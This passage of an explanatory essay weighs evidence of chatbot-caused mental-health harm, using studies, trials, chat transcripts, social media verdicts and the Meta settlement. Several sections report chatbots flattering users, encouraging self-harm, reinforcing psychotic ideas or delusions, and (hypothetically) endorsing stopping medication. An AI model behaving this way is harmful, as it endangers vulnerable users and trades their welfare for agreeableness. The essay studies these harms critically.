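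A study that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice gives that defence some support. Earlier anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but earlier dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) includes this study among its 119 papers. The study's findings concern the average adolescent, so they can't rule out serious harm to a few.

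*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a more alarming survey, in which 14.7 percent of 3,466 American adolescents said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If that is even roughly right, such replies are far from rare. But the figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and how they interpreted it, and it does not show how many came to harm.

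Randomised trials can separate the effects of using a chatbot from problems people already had, because chance decides who uses it. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary). They also saw more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to someone who talks with a companion app every night.

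An earlier trial gave 981 people different kinds of chatbot. Diel and colleagues report that participants who chose to use theirs more ended up lonelier or otherwise worse off socially, and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) adds that every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial could not compare using one with not using one.

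Other trials have found benefits, mostly from apps built for therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds a reduction in depression of 0.4 standard deviations, four times the change in loneliness in the deactivation trial. It finds no effect on anxiety. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the well-being app Flourish, loneliness fell faster among people who had the app, but their negative feelings did not change.

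Some of this research comes from the companies that sell the apps. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Limbic, tested the company's app on 540 adults with anxiety or depression in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. People used the app 2.4 times as often as a digital workbook, but symptoms improved about as much with either. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of a chatbot from Slingshot AI. Average symptoms fell considerably, although 57 percent of participants did not respond. The study had no comparison group, and people who join a study when they feel bad often improve anyway.

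None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. At 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a group of 625 would average one suicide about every 11 years. McFadyen and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a risk of self-harm, as ethics boards would generally expect. They found no difference in adverse events between the app and the workbook, which is reassuring about the people they studied but not about those most likely to appear in a lawsuit.

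Much of the remaining research tests chatbots without following any users. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes a study in which every version of ChatGPT tested gave some inappropriate replies to prompts written to sound psychotic. Diel and colleagues conclude that nobody has studied whether such replies damage users' mental health. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found no study that had followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide.

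### What a transcript can add

A transcript can help with specific causation even when general research is this limited. It records what the chatbot wrote, how the user responded, and the order of events. Suppose Vance's log shows that she complained about side effects on Monday, received the reply about knowing her own body, and wrote on Tuesday that the app had persuaded her to stop her pills. That would be much stronger evidence than knowing only that she used Duskwell and then had a seizure. The reply would matter far less if she had said on Monday that she had already thrown the pills away.

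The content of a conversation can also link it to an injury. If a chatbot writes out an unusual schedule for reducing a drug dose and the patient's pill box matches it day by day, the match is probably not a coincidence.

A long log can also show a gradual change. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a psychiatric case report, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the three months before. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and its answers to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so her doctors had to look for a physical illness. The log showed a possible source for some of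 her ideas, but not why she became ill.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors similarly judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, but not the main cause. A chat log does not show other factors, such as drug use or an argument at dinner, unless the user mentions them.

A transcript also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Vance had stopped taking her pills once before and might have stopped again after reading an internet forum. A suicidal teenager without a chatbot might have confided in his mother or in nobody. Lawyers in the Raine case can read every message and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

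How much a damaging reply should shift the odds depends on how often similar replies appear in other people's logs. Of the 14,140 deaths in the earlier example, suppose that such replies appear in half of the 140 that the chatbot caused, which is 70. If they also appear in one in 1,000 of the other 14,000 cases, that adds 14. A family with such a transcript would then have a 70 in 84 chance of being right, or 83 percent, compared with 1 percent before anyone read the log. But if they appear in one in 20 of the other cases, that adds 700, and the family's chance is only 9 percent. A jury that sees only one shocking transcript cannot tell which rate applies.

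### The records that companies hold

AI companies are in the best position to find out whether their products contributed to the deaths, because they have the logs of both the users who died and those who came to no harm. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford researchers to compare patients' chats with their treatment records. This should help establish whether symptoms or heavy use came first. But the study will cover only people who needed treatment, so it cannot show how many others had similar conversations and stayed well.

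To settle general causation, researchers would need to link chat records to deaths and hospital admissions, then compare users who had different versions of the same chatbot. Software companies often release a change to some users before others. If the company picks those users at random, the two groups should otherwise have the same risk.

Even 100 million users might not be enough to detect a small rise in suicides if researchers studied everyone together. If half of them got a new version that raised suicides by 1 percent, that half would have 70 extra deaths in a year, but chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 100. The effect would be easier to detect if the danger fell mainly on people already in crisis. Suppose 150,000 users had shown signs of suicidal planning before the change, and 1 percent of them would die within a year anyway. If all 70 extra deaths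 occurred in this group, researchers would be comparing about 820 deaths on the new version with 750 on the old one, and chance would typically account for a difference of only about 30. That would be suggestive but not conclusive. Including hospital admissions for self-harm, which are much more common than suicides, would give a clearer answer.

Researchers would not have to give suicidal people a worse chatbot to test for a causal effect. OpenAI has acknowledged that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and it introduced memory across chats the same month. If some users received either change earlier than others, researchers could compare the two groups using the company's existing records. They would still need a secure way to match those records with medical ones, since few users expected anyone to read their chats alongside their hospital files.

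## What has made evidence of harm hold up

No jury has decided a chatbot injury suit, but two juries found against social media companies in March 2026. Those suits raise much the same problem of causation as the chatbot cases. The social media companies also held most of the relevant records, but the plaintiffs had obtained some of them before trial.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She testified that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health.

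Kaley's lawyers blamed features that keep people watching, such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Jurors had to ignore the posts and videos themselves, because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act shields companies from liability for what their users post. Under California's "substantial factor" test, Kaley did not have to prove that the apps were the only cause of her illness, or even the main one.

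Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than a social network. Its data showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, for about a minute a day on average. That is good evidence about Shorts, but Shorts launched in 2020, when she was already a teenager, so it reveals little about the years when she was 6 to 12.

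After deliberating for more than 40 hours, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, with two of the twelve jurors consistently dissenting. On the *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), the jury also found that the company knew, or should have known, that its product was dangerous to a minor who used it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta ($4.2 million of the total) and 30 percent to YouTube ($1.8 million).

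The expert evidence was the most disputed part of the case. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for Kaley that social media can be addictive. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that many experts reject this premise, and that the lawyers had relabelled editorial choices about other people's posts as design defects. The critics can also cite a National Academies committee, which concluded in 2023 that published studies did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. But that conclusion is about the average teenager, and Kaley's lawyers had to prove only what happened to one heavy user.

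Two jurors spoke to reporters afterwards, according to AFP's *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate*. One, who gave her name as Victoria, said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "changed it back and forth" on the stand, which "didn't sit well with us". She also said the jury had looked closely at what the platforms had in place to protect Kaley. The other, Matthew, said the jurors went through each witness's evidence in turn. Neither mentioned the science of addiction in the remarks AFP quotes.

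Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, agrees that Zuckerberg's testimony mattered. In Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, he attributes its effect to having caught a well-prepared witness off guard. The jurors' account is better evidence of what persuaded them, since a trial lawyer gains clients from stories about his skill, but it is still only two people's recollection. A sceptic could also question Victoria's remark as evidence of harm, because a nervous or badly briefed executive can contradict himself about a product that hurt nobody.

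She also said the jurors had calculated compensation by starting from an average salary, considering what work Kaley could realistically do, and projecting the result over 40 years. "We wanted them to feel it," she said of the companies. That is a proper aim for punitive damages but not for compensation, and it is unclear from the report which she meant.

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13 (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). The verdict has survived the trial judge's review, but an appeals court has not yet ruled on it, and civil appeals in California usually take more than a year.

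### New Mexico and the states' settlement

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law. The state said the company knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. Part of the state's evidence came from investigators who opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded how adults approached them. Meta's lawyers attacked the investigation's methods, but they could not blame a careless user for what happened to a decoy account.

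The jury set Meta's penalty at $375 million by counting thousands of separate violations, so nobody had to determine how ill any child became. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, which means the jury counted at least 75,000. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and restricted Meta's AI chatbots. Meta says it disagrees with the verdict.

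A third trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey representing a much larger group of states. The states alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data from children under 13. In June, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had rejected Meta's request to end the case without a trial, because the two sides disagreed about facts that a jury would have to settle.

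OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states said Meta had known about these risks and hidden them. Michigan Public reports testimony that Meta's internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly admitted. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly although very few teenagers used it.

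In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts suing Meta in related federal cases described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then stopped the work. The company replied that the method was flawed, which is a fair objection because people who know they have quit something may expect to feel better and say so. But Meta could have run a better study. Project Mercury is good evidence that Meta had a reason to investigate further, but weaker evidence that Facebook makes people depressed.

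Meta settled in the second week of the trial. The states will receive between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. ABC News gives a maximum of $18 billion. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted Meta would ever owe the contingent part, because it depends on other companies that were not in the lawsuit. She still approved the deal the same day.

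*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists changes to the apps, including a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift, and an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the states.

The settlement is poor evidence of causation. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the states were suing largely over deception, which they could have proved without showing that Instagram had made any particular child ill. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, treats the settlement as a compromise and notes that the four states had sought roughly $200 billion. A company facing that figure might pay $17 billion even if it expected to win. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits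 on teen social media use* (2026), the deal does not release claims by individuals or schools, so injured users still have to prove their own cases.

### Five kinds of evidence

The social media plaintiffs relied on several kinds of evidence that also appeared in the older disputes. Each kind helps against some of the four reframings but is nearly useless against others.

| Type of evidence | Where it appeared | Reframing it answers | What it leaves standing |
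|---|---|---|---|
| Contemporaneous records | Photographs of Liebeck's burns, Tesla's crash data, Cruise's video, Adam Raine's chat logs | The injury is trivial; the user alone is to blame | The case is an isolated accident |
| Earlier complaints known to the maker | McDonald's 700 burn reports, the first crash at Bigbee's phone booth, the Therac-25 overdose in Hamilton | The case is an isolated accident | The user is to blame |
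| Internal warnings | Fujitsu's log of Horizon errors, Meta's research on young users | The case is an isolated accident; in part, the user is to blame | Doubt that the product caused this person's injury |
| Independent reproduction | The Therac-25 keystrokes, New Mexico's decoy accounts | The user is to blame | The fault hardly ever hurts anyone |
| Population studies | Bendectin and breast implants, where they favoured the makers | The case is an isolated accident, if the studies find an effect | The user is to blame |

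None of the five rebuts the charge that a claimant wants money. Liebeck did want money, as does nearly everyone who sues for damages. Good evidence makes the motive irrelevant, because the depth of a burn doesn't depend on whether the patient wants compensation. The best direct reply is usually something the claimant did before hiring a lawyer, such as Liebeck's first letter, in which she also asked McDonald's to lower the temperature of its coffee.

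Records from the time of an incident are hard to attack because nobody made them with a lawsuit in mind, but for the same reason they may not help the claimant. Both sides could base an argument on Tesla's crash data, and in the Audi case from *60 Minutes*, what the mother said after the accident counted against her.

Internal warnings are stronger evidence than earlier complaints because they can show how the company understood those complaints. If Duskwell's managers had written in a memo that lonely users treat the app as a doctor, the company could hardly call Vance's conversations unforeseeable. But the memo would not show whether she would have stopped taking her pills even without the app.

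Reproducing a chatbot's fault is harder than reproducing a typing error. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same message can produce a safe reply one day and a dangerous one the next. A tester would have to run Vance's conversation perhaps 1,000 times and count how often the app endorsed stopping the pills. If it did so in 300 runs, the reply she received was ordinary behaviour, but if it did so in only two, Duskwell could fairly call it a rare failure. The tester would also need the version she used, with whatever it had stored about her. Companies retire old models, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so a claimant's lawyer would have to ask early for a court order to preserve a copy.

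Whether a claim needs population studies depends on the injury. Liebeck didn't need them because doctors can see what hot liquid does to skin. Kaley's jury also reached its verdict without settled research, but later findings could undermine it much more easily. Outside court, harms that outsiders can trace to one technical fault have also been acknowledged more often. Allmendinger and colleagues, for example, found that companies told investors about system failures far more often than about harms to society.

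### The rigged General Motors test

People who are right about a danger can still discredit themselves. On November 17, 1992, the NBC programme *Dateline* broadcast a report on General Motors pickup trucks built between 1973 and 1987. GM had mounted the trucks' fuel tanks on the sides, outside the steel frame, where another vehicle could hit them. The report ran for about 15 minutes and included about a minute of crash tests. In one test, a truck caught fire when a car hit its side.

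NBC did not tell viewers that its consultants had taped toy rocket engines under the truck as igniters and set them off by remote control at the moment of impact. The truck also had a badly fitting fuel cap and a tank filled to the brim, so fuel spilled when the car hit. A tip led GM to the wrecked trucks in a junkyard, and it obtained a video a firefighter had shot at the scene. X-rays of the tank showed no puncture, although NBC had suggested that the crash caused one.

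GM sued NBC on February 8, 1993, and presented its findings at a long press conference. NBC apologised on air the next evening and agreed to pay GM's costs of about $2 million. The president of NBC News resigned three weeks later. NBC's consultants maintained that a broken headlight, not the igniters, had started the fire, but by then few people would have believed them even if they were right.

Other evidence about the tanks was much better. Four days before GM's press conference, a Georgia jury had awarded $105 million to the parents of Shannon Moseley, a 17-year-old who burned to death in one of the trucks. Ronald Elwell, a former GM engineer who used to testify for the company, told the jurors about internal tests in which the tanks had split open. GM had also moved the tank inside the frame when it redesigned the truck for 1988.

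GM answered that the trucks met the federal crash standard and that their overall safety record was good. A Georgia appeals court threw out the Moseley verdict in 1994, largely because jurors had heard about other lawsuits without proof that the crashes involved were similar. That October, however, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced an initial finding that the trucks were defective. He estimated that about 150 people had died who would have survived their crashes if there had been no fire. GM disputed the finding. In December the government dropped its case in return for about $51 million for safety programmes, and GM never had to recall the trucks.

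NBC's test could not show whether the tanks were dangerous, because a truck with igniters under it will burn wherever the tank is. Exposing the test did not settle the question either, but it gave GM a true story about dishonest accusers that was far easier to explain than the crash statistics. Elwell's testimony and the government's figures held up because they did not depend on the broadcast.

### Funding, narrow claims and whole transcripts

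Walter Olson, who later founded Overlawyered, argued in *It Didn't Start with Dateline NBC* (1993) that television reports on dangerous cars had repeatedly used consultants without telling viewers that they also worked for plaintiffs' lawyers. Olson was not neutral, but his complaint was fair. Critics of tort reform make the same complaint about the tobacco money behind local groups.

Undisclosed money did more damage in a British case. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. He did not reveal that lawyers preparing a suit against the manufacturers were paying him. A journalist, Brian Deer, exposed the payments in 2004, and most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation within weeks. Large studies found no link. Lawyers pay most expert witnesses, and the payment does not make their research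 wrong. But few people look at the data again after someone else exposes the payment, whereas opponents have to argue with the data if the researcher disclosed it at the start.

Claimants also weaken their case by claiming too much. Kaley's lawyers told a jury that certain features were a substantial factor in one young woman's illness. California's attorney general made a broader claim before the Oakland trial, accusing Meta of helping to fuel a mental health crisis "in a Generation of Children". A critic can answer the broader claim with the National Academies' conclusion, and readers may then assume that the narrower claim has been refuted too. Liebeck's defenders made a smaller version of this mistake when they overstated the extent of her third-degree burns, which gave critics an error to correct.

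Excerpts create the same weakness. In American courts, a party who reads out part of a document can be made to show jurors any other part that fairness requires. Newspapers have no such rule, so a family's lawyer can release the ten worst lines of a chat, and the company will then release ten that favor it. If Vance's lawyer published the whole log, readers would see the notice she tapped past and every time the app suggested calling her doctor. They would also see that nothing important had been held back. But she would lose her privacy, which is a strong reason for families to give the full record to the court or to independent experts and keep it off the internet.

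Volunteering the bad facts may itself help. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, published in 1993 by the psychologists Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle, includes one experiment in which 148 students heard a negligence case. Some heard damaging information about the plaintiff's main witness from the defence, some heard it first from the plaintiff's own lawyer, and some did not hear it at all. The information did less harm when the plaintiff's lawyer raised it first, apparently because listeners found that lawyer more credible. Vance's lawyer could therefore mention the earlier month without pills in the first sentence about her medical history.

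### Warning people about misleading arguments

A claimant cannot control what the other side says, so researchers have asked whether an audience can learn in advance to resist misleading arguments. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tested this on climate change in *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation* (2017). In their first experiment, with 714 Americans, an article that gave equal space to a scientist and a contrarian lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree. The article did not have this effect on people who had first read an explanation of how such false balance misleads.

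Their second experiment, with 392 people, used a petition in which thousands of supposed experts rejected the scientific consensus. The warning described the general trick of citing unqualified experts, using old cigarette advertising as the example, and did not mention the petition or its claims. Without the warning, the petition swayed supporters of free markets most. People who read the warning were much less affected. This matters for early claims of harm because the type of argument a company will make is fairly predictable, even though nobody can know in advance exactly what it will say.

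In *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied replies given after a misleading argument. In six experiments, mostly about vaccines, 1,773 participants heard or read someone casting doubt on the science. An opponent could reply by correcting the facts or by naming the misleading technique. For example, if the sceptic demanded a vaccine that was 100 percent safe, the opponent could point out that no medicine meets that standard. Either reply reduced the damage compared with leaving the sceptic unanswered, but neither removed it entirely, and using both worked no better than using one.

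Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Viewers became about 5 percent better at recognising a technique when asked within a day. That is useful for a cheap advertisement, but recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than resisting it in an argument one cares about. Tobia Spampatti and colleagues (2024) gave 6,816 people in 12 countries one of six warnings before showing them climate disinformation, and found that the warnings offered almost no protection. These warnings stressed matters such as trust in scientists and did not name techniques, so the study limits Cook's result but does not contradict it.

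Warnings can also make people distrust true claims as well as false ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot fake news. Players did not get better at telling false items from true ones, but rated more items of both kinds as false. A campaign that taught the public to spot the four reframings could fail in the same way. People might learn to dismiss any mention of the user's conduct, including Vance's earlier month without pills, which is real evidence about the cause.

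These experiments on warnings and rebuttals mostly dealt with climate change, vaccines and fake news, where scientists had already settled the main facts and the experimenters knew which side was misleading. When a claim of harm is new, nobody knows yet which side is misleading. None of the experiments involved a lawsuit, an injured claimant or a company's statement about an AI product. The study of stealing thunder did use a lawsuit, but it tested the effect of a lawyer's candour rather than a warning.

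### Problems with the comparison

The table has a serious weakness. Its episodes are famous because of how they ended, so it shows what evidence the successful claims had but not how many failed claims had the same evidence. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose lawyers find internal warnings in 30 of every 100 valid claims and in 15 of every 100 mistaken ones. If a claim had an even chance of being valid, finding a warning would raise that chance to two in three, which is helpful but far from proof. Someone who had read only about famous victories would think the warning nearly conclusive.

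The episodes that went against claimants suggest caution about two rows, those on the number of complaints and on internal warnings. Many Audi owners and women with breast implants came forward, which shows that people can complain in large numbers and still be wrong about the cause. Mariann Hopkins won her implant case against Dow Corning after her lawyers showed the jury company documents in which employees worried about leaking silicone. The documents were real and the company had tested its product poorly, but later studies found no link between implants and the kind of disease she had. Kaley's verdict will look much like Hopkins's if researchers eventually find that endless feeds do not worsen depression.

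Evidence can win in court without protecting a claimant's reputation or moving politicians to act. Liebeck won her case with photographs, earlier complaints and testimony from a McDonald's manager, but most people never saw this evidence, so it did not protect her name. The Horizon claimants had a High Court judgment in their favour by December 2019, yet Parliament did not clear the remaining convictions until 2024, a few months after a television drama about Alan Bates drew millions of viewers and moved politicians to act.

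For a fairer test, researchers could record now which kinds of evidence each of the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI contains, predict the results, and compare those predictions with what judges and juries decide. Settlements may leave few decisions to compare. In the second Los Angeles social media case, Meta settled during jury selection, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Snap, the only defendant left, then settled too, as CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports, so the jurors never heard the evidence.
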